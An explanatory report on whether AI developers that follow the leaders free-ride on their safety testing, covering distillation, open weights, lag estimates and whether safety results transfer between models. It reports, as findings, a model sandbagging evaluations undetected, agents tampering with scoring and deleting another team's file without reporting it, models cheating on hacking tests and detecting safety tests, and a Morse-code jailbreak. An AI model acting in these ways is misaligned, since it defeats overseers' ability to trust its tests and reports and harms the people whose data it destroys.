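# Free-riding on safety testing by fast-following AI developers

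## Leading developers, followers and the generic-drug comparison

Free-riding means benefiting from something others paid for without sharing the cost. In artificial intelligence, the problem arises over safety testing, which examines what harm a new model could do and how well its safeguards hold. The company that first reaches a given level of capability (the leader) spends money and time on these tests before release. Other companies (followers) reach a similar level later, by copying, by their own work or by both. The Chinese developer DeepSeek put its V4 model about three to six months behind the best models, according to Lawfare. Can a follower match the leader's capabilities without bearing the same testing costs?

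For the most part, a follower can skip its own safety tests. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most efforts to manage AI risk remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to require some practices by law. The report also noted that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. It is less clear whether a follower that skips its own tests benefits from the leader's, or whether the leader's tests provide any information about the follower's model.

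### How developers build and release a model

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, programming or operating a computer. Developers first collect and clean a huge number of examples, many of them from the internet. In pre-training, an algorithm uses these examples to adjust the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model with selected examples, human ratings and automatic rewards for correct answers, alternating between training and testing until it behaves as they want. They also train it at this stage to refuse harmful requests.

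The developer then builds a system around the model. ChatGPT, for instance, combines models with a chat interface, web access and other components. Filters that block harmful requests or answers are also part of the system outside the model. A leader's safeguards are therefore partly in the weights and partly outside them, and a follower that obtains one part does not automatically obtain the other.

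The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and users send requests through an app or a programming interface. This lets the developer watch for misuse, suspend accounts and correct faults. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Its developer cannot recall the copies, and users can remove its safeguards far more easily than those of a closed model.

Followers can learn even from a closed model through distillation, which means training a student model on the outputs of a usually stronger teacher model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes distillation as a common and legitimate method that leading companies use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Competitors can also use it to gain capabilities faster and more cheaply than they could through independent work. In September 2026 three US agencies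 accused six Chinese companies of doing this systematically, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation needs an existing teacher, so it cannot by itself put a company ahead of the leader.

### What safety testing covers

Safety testing includes checking for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could enable severe harm such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability before releasing the model in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. That put the model at the "Critical" level in the company's risk framework.

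Testers also study what a model tends to do, as distinct from what it is able to do. EU documents call these tendencies "propensities". OpenAI ran Astra through a simulation built on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks and counted how often the model's behaviour was flagged for serious misconduct. Astra received about half as many flags as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Developers test safeguards to find out whether someone determined to misuse the model can get past them. The usual method is red-teaming, in which people or automated systems act as attackers and try jailbreaks, which are requests phrased or disguised so that the model complies when it should refuse. OpenAI used both its own and outside testers on Astra. It also reran attacks from earlier rounds to check that old weaknesses had not returned.

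Outside evaluators can do any of this work. Anthropic reported that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Claude Opus 5's hacking abilities in simulated networks. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic judged the risk from automated AI research to be low, and findings from the independent evaluator METR were consistent with that judgment. Developers usually publish the results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. The Claude Opus 4.6 system card (Anthropic, 2026) covers safeguards, honesty, dangerous capabilities, the ability to commit sabotage, and whether the model can tell it is being tested, among many other topics.

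Safeguards and safety testing are separate expenses, and a follower can spend less on either. OpenAI added monitoring for misbehaviour to all outside use of Astra that involves tools, which it said takes significant computing power. Safety testing includes measuring how much misbehaviour this safeguard misses.

Even thorough testing leaves doubt about the model under test, and a follower that relies on a leader's results inherits that doubt. Bengio and colleagues point out that a red team's failure to find a risk does not show that the risk is low, and that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. OpenAI found that when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being detected.

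### Three behaviours under one name

"Free-riding" can refer to copying a leader's capabilities, relying on its safety results, or releasing a model with little or no testing. A company may do all three or any one without the others.

A company that distils a leader's model and then pays for a full set of tests on the result, including outside evaluation, saves money on development but not on testing. The leader may have a grievance, since leading companies' terms of service often forbid such copying, but the public has as much safety evidence about the copy as about the original.

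A follower might train a model from scratch and tell a regulator that the model is no more capable than the leader's, so the leader's test results should count for both. This would be reliance, which means using another company's test results to meet one's own duty to show safety. Something similar already happens within companies. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than its earlier Mythos 5, so it gave Opus 5 the protections already in place for Claude Opus 4.8. But Anthropic was comparing its own models and had full records of both, while a follower would have only what the leader chose to publish.

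Some developers also assess a new model by its "marginal risk", the risk it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. This approach lets a follower treat a rival's earlier release as its baseline. Bengio and colleagues warn that small additions, each acceptable alone, can add up to a large increase in total risk.

A third company might train its model independently, without relying on anyone else's results, and release it after a few days of checks. It saves money and launches earlier, while other people bear much of the added risk. Economists would call this risk to outsiders an externality. The company is free-riding in the strict sense only if it also benefits from others' testing, for example because customers have seen the leaders' models perform safely and assume that its model is similar.

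The distinction matters for policy because blocking the accounts a distiller uses would not affect a company that trained its model independently and skipped safety tests, and requiring those tests would not stop distillation.

### When test results are a public good

In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that people who do not pay cannot easily be stopped from using. A lighthouse is the textbook example. Knowledge is often a public good too, and *Medicine For Tomorrow* (2010), on American biomedical research, concludes that there is therefore no easy answer to how best to direct resources to producing it. If everyone can use a finding, each firm would rather another firm paid for it.

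*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust to manage training data, applies the idea to AI. It treats the safety of AI systems as a public good and argues that developers have an incentive to free-ride on data that others collect to make models safer. It adds that developers who spend longer collecting such data are plausibly less competitive, though this depends on how much customers respond to safety, which is uncertain.

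Some products of safety testing fit the definition well. For example, researchers have found that putting a harmful request into Morse code could get it past a model's refusal training. Any number of developers can check their models for the same weakness without loss to the discoverer, and nobody can charge for the finding once it is public. The same is true of a new test method, or of evidence that models above some level of skill start to give real help with a particular kind of attack.

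A result about one model may be much less useful to other developers. If a leader reports that its model withstood a month of attempted jailbreaks, everyone can read the report, but it covers only that model's weights and filters. Customers of that model benefit, while a rival benefits only to the extent that its own model would have behaved the same way. If the rival's model would have behaved differently, the report gives the rival no safety information to free-ride on.

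Leaders can also keep their results secret so that others can't use them, and Bengio and colleagues observe that much information about internal evaluations never becomes public. Some reasons for secrecy are legitimate. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) points out that some results could demonstrate new offensive technologies. Others could reveal a coming product and lead competitors to rush their own. Scores on dangerous capabilities also tend to track general ability, so a rival may learn from them that it is behind and decide to sacrifice safety to catch up.

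Keeping test results secret, however, does not recover what the leading AI developer spent on the tests, and a follower that never meant to use the results still saves that money. *Knowledge Sharing as a Social Dilemma in Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Kim, 2016) reaches a related conclusion, that secrecy about clinical-trial data does not as such solve the public-good problem in drug development, where regulation already protects the first company's drug against generic competition.

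### The comparison with generic drugs

Medicines regulation has long dealt with a similar problem. A company with a new drug must run trials in people to show that it is safe and that it works. Syed argues in *Does Pharma Need Patents?* (2025) that the company produces two separate pieces of knowledge: what the compound is, and how safe and effective it is in humans. The trials account for around 70% of development costs, according to the studies the industry prefers. Once the compound is known, a later company can work out how to make it and sell a generic copy.

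The cost of selling that copy depends heavily on how the law treats the first company's trials. The law can require the generic company to repeat them, let it rely on the existing results, or let it rely on them in return for payment. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU let a generic company rely on the existing results if it proves that its product is equivalent to the original. According to Above the Law, several trade agreements between the European Free Trade Association (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland) and countries in Asia and Latin America allow a country to let later applicants rely on test data if the first applicant receives adequate compensation.

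The most serious flaw in the generic-drug comparison is that a follower's model is not the same product as the leader's. A generic contains the same molecule as the drug regulators have already assessed, so a trial of one is evidence about the other. A student model distilled from a leader's has its own weights and training run, and the teacher's answers may be only part of its training data. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in April 2026 that such copies lack the full capabilities of the American originals and that their makers can deliberately strip out security protections, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Anthropic also considers copies unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, though it has a commercial interest in stopping such copying and its announcement includes no test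 of a copied model.

How closely a follower's model matches the original depends on how the follower obtained it. A company that hosts an open-weight model unchanged has exactly the same weights, the closest AI equivalent of the same molecule, although its filters may differ or be absent. A company that trains those weights further has altered the product. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) suggests that regulators could require such a company to show that the modified model meets safety benchmarks like the original, much as a generic manufacturer must show the same active ingredient, dosage form and strength. A distilled or independently trained model shares no weights with the original, so any claim that the two are equivalent has to rest on how they behave.

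A generic drug company saves money because the law requires safety evidence but, in Syed's account, lets imitators use the innovator's data. An AI follower can avoid the expense without using anyone's data where no law requires evidence about its model.

The drug comparison, together with the rules for pesticides and chemicals, suggests four responses. Under reliance, a follower would show that its model is close enough to one already assessed and use the leader's results for the rest. Exclusivity would forbid this for a fixed period so that the leader could recover its costs. Compensation would let the follower use the results if it paid part of their cost. The fourth response is a duty to show safety, which the other three presuppose, because without it a follower has no reason to use the leader's evidence, let alone pay for it.

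The remaining response is universal or shared testing. Regulators could require every developer to test its own model, and developers could cut the expense by sharing methods and evaluators. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes an early example of sharing, in which OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal evaluations on the other's public models in 2025. The companies pooled expertise, but each result still applied only to the model tested.

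## How followers obtain a leader's capabilities

A follower can narrow the gap by training on the leader's outputs, building on open weights, reproducing published methods, hiring people who know the leader's work, or doing its own research. Each route saves a different cost, and only some require the follower to wait for the leader to release a model. Companies often combine them. In November 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described collecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translating them with a second OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples to train an open-weight model from China's Alibaba. The case appears in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents.

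### Distillation

To distil a closed model, a follower must be able to send it requests. The follower writes questions in the area it wants to improve, such as programming, and records the closed model's answers. It discards or corrects the weak answers, then trains its own model to produce answers like those that remain. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to companies short of chips because they can reuse a single expensive query many times.

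Distillation needs little data by the standards of AI training. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the research group Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 can be distilled with about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens (the words and word fragments that models process). The essay roughly estimates, from patchy evidence, that distillation lets a company approach a leader's broad capabilities with several times less computing power. The reduction can be much larger for a narrow skill such as mathematics.

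Student models are less capable than their teacher, and small ones are much less capable. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition, and 71.5% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. A student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% and 62.1%, while one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9% and 33.8%. Distilled models may also do well on popular benchmarks but worse on other tasks. To reason well across many settings, a model usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning, in which it improves through trial and error, and the follower still has to pay for that training.

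A follower needs access to a leader's model to distill it, but can start very soon after getting that access. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from a US think tank, includes the allegation that the Chinese company MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release. A leader can make distillation much harder by keeping a model for internal use or offering it only to selected customers.

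### Open weights

A follower that builds on open weights skips pre-training and needs only the download and enough chips to train the model further. But it must wait until someone publishes the weights, and the companies with the strongest models generally don't publish theirs, so this route alone gets a follower only to the level of the best open model. According to Epoch AI, Alibaba releases most of its models openly but keeps its best ones closed.

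American companies use this route too. Hsiao (2026) reported in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent US developers were building products on Chinese open models.

### Published methods and hired staff

A follower can also learn how a leader built a model and repeat the work. Sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough. When DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, outsiders knew only the outline of its design. Within seven months a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy where AlphaFold 2 scored about 90%. Several companies released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, the first such model. Epoch AI estimates that one of them, DeepSeek's R1, took about a tenth of o1's training computation, though its figure for o1 is speculative.

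Copying a leader's methods saves a follower much of the cost of finding out which ideas work. The follower doesn't need to use the leader's model, but it has to wait for a paper, an announcement or some other clue. It then has to train its own model, which might take three months, while the leader moves further ahead. Followers that copy methods also still need to run experiments. MiniMax and Z.AI (also called Zhipu AI) still use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs.

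Researchers who change employers can bring unpublished knowledge, including which approaches failed. A company that hires them may learn about a method before the leader releases any model that uses it. But leaders have more money to attract and keep researchers. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Staff and ideas also move from followers to leaders, particularly when the followers publish their work.

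### Independent research

A company that develops its own methods needs skilled researchers and a great deal of computing power for experiments. It avoids none of the costs the leader bore, but it doesn't have to wait for anyone, and only this route can put it ahead of the leader. DeepSeek, for instance, devised a way to reduce the memory models use and a form of reinforcement learning that needs less computing power.

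A shortage of computing power limits how far followers can get this way. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Z.AI combined. Epoch AI expects the shortage to make some followers more inventive, but doubts that they will find new methods faster than companies that can run many more experiments. OpenAI and Google, which have far more chips than the followers, developed modern language models and reasoning models.

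### The September 2026 advisory

The US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of systematic distillation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They allege that the companies broke US developers' terms of use to extract billions of tokens, probably with the Chinese government's awareness, and that distillation is the core of the companies' strategy. The agencies do not object to distillation as such.

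| Company, with its models named | Period alleged | US models said to have been copied |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (R1, V3) | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude 3.7, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1; Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews; GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4 Mini, GPT-4 Nano and GPT-5; Grok 4 |
| Moonshot AI (Kimi K2, Kimi K3) | Since at least mid-2025 | GPT-4o for K2 and Claude Fable 5 for K3; also other Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models |
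| Alibaba (Qwen) | Late 2025 | Claude 4, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet, GPT-5 |
| MiniMax (M2) | Late 2025 | Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus; Gemini 1, 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro |
| StepFun (Step 4) | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5; several versions of GPT-5, 5.1 and 5.2 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus |

The agencies claim that companies distilling at this scale develop models in significantly less time and at lower cost, but their summary gives no figure for either. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data obtained through distillation.

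The entry for DeepSeek conflicts with the models' release dates. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Of the twelve US models listed, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps the one the agencies call GPT-4 Mini were available by then. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 in February 2025, and the other Claude models listed, GPT-5 and Grok 4 came later, so the original R1 cannot have learned from any of them. The list also omits o1, the reasoning model that people most often compared R1 to.

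Later versions of R1 and V3 could explain much of the list. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025, when Claude 3.7 and the Gemini 2.5 previews were already available. It released V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December, late enough to draw on all the remaining models. But a campaign that ended in mid-2025 could not have used Claude Opus 4.1 or GPT-5, released in August, or Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September. So even if "R1" and "V3" cover every update, either the period or the list is wrong. The agencies may have merged several episodes into one. Their list is weak evidence about how DeepSeek made the R1 that drew worldwide attention in January 2025, though it doesn't rule out earlier distillation from GPT-4o.

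MiniMax's entry has a similar but smaller problem. The company released M2 in October 2025, before Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November, so Gemini 3 Pro could have contributed only to a later update.

DeepSeek had already answered a similar charge in September 2025, when *Nature* published the company's paper on R1. DeepSeek's researchers said the model had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its base model had been trained on web pages, some of which contained AI-generated text. Alibaba did not respond to Reuters' request for comment on its use of American models' outputs. At talks in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique, according to a US official. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitment. Reuters found that Chinese government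 documents encourage distillation but do not tell companies to distil American models.

### The accusations about Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and published its weights later that month, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. Within a week Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said Moonshot had built a sophisticated platform to copy Anthropic's Fable model without being detected. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, recounts this charge and a related one from the US Treasury secretary, who said officials were finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. On September 30, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale, according to Ruberry (2026) in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

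Moonshot could have copied from Fable 5 when it built Kimi K3, but the timing limits how much of K3's capability this could explain. Fable 5 came out 37 days before K3, according to the timeline in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. That is long enough to collect Fable 5's answers and use them in post-training, but probably too short to pre-train a large model and then refine it. Moonshot must have done most of the work on K3 before Fable 5 was public, although it could have used older American models during that time.

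K3 also scored somewhat lower than its alleged teacher, Fable 5. SCSP gives K3 158 and Fable 5 163 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks. A student model can learn from a teacher without matching it, so the lower score doesn't rule out that Moonshot used Fable 5's answers. Proof that it did wouldn't show how much worse K3 would have been without them.

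### How much of the catch-up distillation explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disputed this, saying distillation was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Fedasiuk, who supports action against fraudulent access, also thinks many in Washington exaggerate the role of distillation. He attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and credits Moonshot with developing its own way to make many AI agents work together. He thinks stopping distillation attacks would slow Chinese progress but not end it.

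SCSP reports that Anthropic alleges Alibaba used more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, MiniMax 13 million, Moonshot 3.4 million and DeepSeek 150,000. These are minimum figures for different periods, and nobody has independently verified them. Epoch AI estimated that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, assuming about 10,000 per exchange. On the same assumption, DeepSeek would have collected 1.5 billion tokens, less than half of what it took to distil R1 into smaller models. The Claude figures therefore support the claim that distillation mattered at Alibaba and MiniMax much more strongly than the claim that it was the core of DeepSeek's work. DeepSeek may have taken more from other companies' models.

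The history of the gap also suggests that distillation is not the whole explanation. On SCSP's approximate reading of Epoch AI's index, the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and about 9 in November 2025. The agencies date the campaigns to "at least late 2024", so most of the narrowing came before the period they describe, and the gap widened during part of it. However, unreported distillation could have begun earlier, and the gap might have widened further without distillation. SCSP cautions that benchmark results cannot separate gains due to Chinese engineering from gains due to copying.

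Epoch AI's estimate of computing power supports the same conclusion. If distillation makes training several times more efficient, that is a large advantage, but not enough by itself to make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power. Most plausibly, distillation gives followers a substantial boost, especially in skills they can target with good examples, but they still need chips and capable researchers to use it.

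### How far behind followers are

Most current estimates of followers' lag compare open-weight models with closed ones. Open-weight models are a fair but imperfect stand-in for followers, since some followers keep their weights private. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on a general index of capability. For each open model, it finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high. On December 3, 2026, the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier.

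The measured lag depends partly on when it is calculated. When Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, the lag was 64 days. It then grew by a day every day because no better open model appeared. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on the same measure, so being in the same country as the leaders does not guarantee a shorter lag.

In cybersecurity the gap looks wider. In October 2026, Epoch AI applied a similar method to an index of hacking and security skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that the best open model, Z.AI's GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests on two slightly older models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them four to seven months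 behind, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

Part of the difference between three months and six to seven comes from timing. Epoch AI published its estimate before K3.1 Pro's weights were available, so the two figures describe different models. But followers also seem to be further behind in cybersecurity than they are overall. In May 2026, Epoch AI calculated that the lag on its own general index had averaged four months since January, which is shorter than the lag it later found in cybersecurity. Lags vary in other areas too. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, gives about seven months for a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

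The measured lag may depend partly on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on those with public test data and by eight to ten months on those with private data. Developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or by training on data that resemble it. A general index that relies on familiar benchmarks could therefore make followers look closer to the leader than they are.

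The cybersecurity figure is more relevant to dangerous capabilities, and even a model six months behind can cause serious harm. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

### The gap if leaders slowed down

None of these estimates shows what would happen if the leaders paused or took longer over each release. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that this matters more than today's gap for deciding whether US companies have room to slow down for safety. They divide Chinese capabilities into homegrown ones, which come from domestic chips, talent and data, and ones derived from the United States. The second group includes gains from distillation, smuggled chips, espionage, returning researchers and the use of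 American models to speed up development. MiniMax's alleged use of Claude Code to write its internal software would be an example of the last.

Suppose a follower is three months behind and the leader stops improving its models for a year. If the follower's progress comes entirely from its own work and continues at the same speed, it catches up after three months and then moves ahead. If its progress depends entirely on the leader's outputs, it approaches the level of the leader's last release and then stalls. Both followers would have the same three-month lag today. Real companies fall somewhere between these extremes, so the dispute over distillation bears on what would happen if the leader paused, as well as on who is to blame. *America First* similarly argues that Chinese companies that depend on American models would not necessarily take the lead if public American models stopped improving.

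If a leader delays a release while it tests the model, followers cannot distil that model until it is released, but they can still improve through their own research or by distilling another leader's model. If the leader continues its research in private during the delay, its real lead may grow even as followers catch up with its public models. Raschka's method cannot detect this because it counts only publicly available models.

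Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that measuring the American lead over China in months understates it, because the advantage lies mainly in having about nine times as much computing power for AI. As AI systems take over more research, more computing power means more automated researchers and more experiments at once, so the United States could slow down and still regain speed later. Parrack also considers how this could fail: China might pool its chips while American companies keep theirs separate, export controls might break down, or the United States might lose its lead by accident.

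## Whether a leader's safety results hold for a follower's model

A follower that catches up after several months releases a model about as capable as one the leader has already tested. How well the leader's results apply to the follower's model depends on what the leader measured. A model's dangerous capabilities, tendencies and safeguards come from different parts of a developer's work, so a follower can match the leader on one while differing widely on another.

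### Dangerous capabilities

Suppose a leader's tests show that its model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack. That result can apply to a follower's model if it is no more capable in general and has had no extra training in hacking. The leader must also have tested its own model with the tools, time and computing power that a determined attacker would use.

Under those conditions, the leader's result sets an upper limit for the follower's model. Hacking draws on general skills such as programming and planning over many steps, so a model that is weak at these is unlikely to be an excellent hacker. The EU's test for treating one model as similar to another is based partly on this reasoning. But the limit doesn't show how far below it a particular model falls, and general benchmark scores can be a poor guide to that.

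Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to Claude Fable 5 on Epoch AI's general index. A week after K3's release in July 2026, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reported a much wider gap in hacking. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used two tests. In one, Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench benchmark, a model has to turn each of 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, into a working attack. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the model earns credit for up to 16 stages of progress. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

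*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and the older Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, while leading US models averaged 76.2%. K3 achieved code execution on none of the 41 flaws, and the leading US models achieved it on an average of 20.

The second test, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, or roughly 20 hours of a human expert's time. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best US models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had done so in six and seven.

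AISI and CAISI gave 95% confidence intervals for their ExploitBench scores and described K3's shortfall as significant. They cautioned that they were less certain of K3's overall hacking ability than of other models' because their estimate for K3 relied on ExploitBench alone. The counts are also small. If the tasks are treated as independent, zero successes in 41 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 9%, and one success in ten is compatible with a rate from under 1% to about 45%. Even 9% is far below the leading models' 49%, so the gap in code execution is unlikely to be due to chance.

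The simulated network had no defenders, and the testers had deliberately built a route through it, so the report doesn't show how often K3 would succeed against a real company. Some of the US models in the comparison may also have been stronger than Fable 5 in general, so part of the gap may reflect general ability.

The rest probably reflects training. A general index averages many skills, so a developer can change one without moving the average much. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness. One conjecture is that the public versions of US models block many hacking requests, which would leave a distiller with few good examples to learn from.

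Moonshot later tried to lower this skill. According to the company's statement in *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), it removed cyber-related data from the training material and reinforcement learning environments for Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026, while keeping general coding skills. If the change worked, K3.1 Pro is worse at hacking than its general score suggests. A follower could also add hacking data to a mediocre model and exceed the leader's ceiling. It might do so by accident, since Williams and colleagues note that improving a legitimate skill can also make a model more useful for causing harm.

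Even within hacking, results on one kind of test don't fully predict results on another. On AISI's 70 narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 came closest to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released 4.3 months earlier. The gap was somewhat longer on simulated networks, where a model has to sustain an attack over many steps, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026).

Followers' models also do not improve equally in every field. CAISI found that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it came out, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. It remained behind older US models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 on hacking and software tasks that require a model to act on its own.

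Comparing two developers' published scores introduces a further error, because models sometimes cheat on capability tests, for example by finding a published solution online. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, examined 22 models on 23 hacking tasks. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating. Cheating inflated some models' scores as much as fivefold. Two models with the same pass rate could therefore differ greatly in skill, so a follower that cites a matching score would need to show that both developers had checked for cheating in the same way.

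### Tendencies

A model's tendencies depend heavily on post-training, including which answers the developer rewards and which shortcuts the developer fails to notice. Two companies that use different rewards can train equally capable models with different tendencies. A leader's safety result holds for a follower's model only if the follower's training produced the same tendencies, and the only practical way to find out is to test the follower's model.

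Gray Swan, a security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker measures how often 20 models cheat when carrying out ordinary tasks as agents. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

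| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide, with an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. The order of the best few models may therefore be due to chance, but the difference between them and the models at the bottom is not.

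General ability does not explain these differences. Raschka's comparison put Kimi K3.1 Pro level with Claude Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1's successor, Fable 5.2, cheated in 4.1% of runs, while Moonshot's entry was among the four open-weight models, all of which cheated in at least 16.6%. InternetUA's *OpenAI and Anthropic agents cheat far less than competitors* (2026, in Ukrainian) identifies Moonshot, Z.AI and Nvidia as the makers of some of the worst performers. The comparison is inexact because Fable 5.2 is newer and probably more capable than K3.1 Pro.

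Cheating rates also differed between models from the same company. Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5. Google released Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon within a week of each other, and they cheated in 18.6% and 8.0% of runs. If results don't carry over between one developer's models, a follower can hardly assume that they carry over from a rival's. The two models that cheated most were closed models from large American companies, so high cheating rates are not limited to followers or open-weight models.

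Testers also define the behaviour differently. In its July 2026 study of cheating in cybersecurity tests, AISI counted any step outside the permitted scope or any action the rules prohibited. AISI used an AI monitor to find these cases and treats its counts as minimums because the monitor can miss some. A follower that reported a low rate on AISI's measure could not compare it directly with a leader's rate on Gray Swan's.

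A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in real use. Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, put models in fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or continued operation. Kimi K2.6 recognised the test and adjusted its answers 60% of the time, compared with 39% for GLM 5.1, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. A leader's model and a follower's model could therefore get identical scores but behave differently outside the test.

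### Whether a student model inherits its teacher's tendencies

Distillation gives some reason to expect a follower's model to behave like the leader's. If the teacher's answers visibly cut corners in code, the student is trained to do the same. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that a teacher can also pass on traits that aren't visible in its answers, an effect they named subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output containing anything besides numbers and separators, and train a student model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often answers "cat", although no training example mentioned cats.

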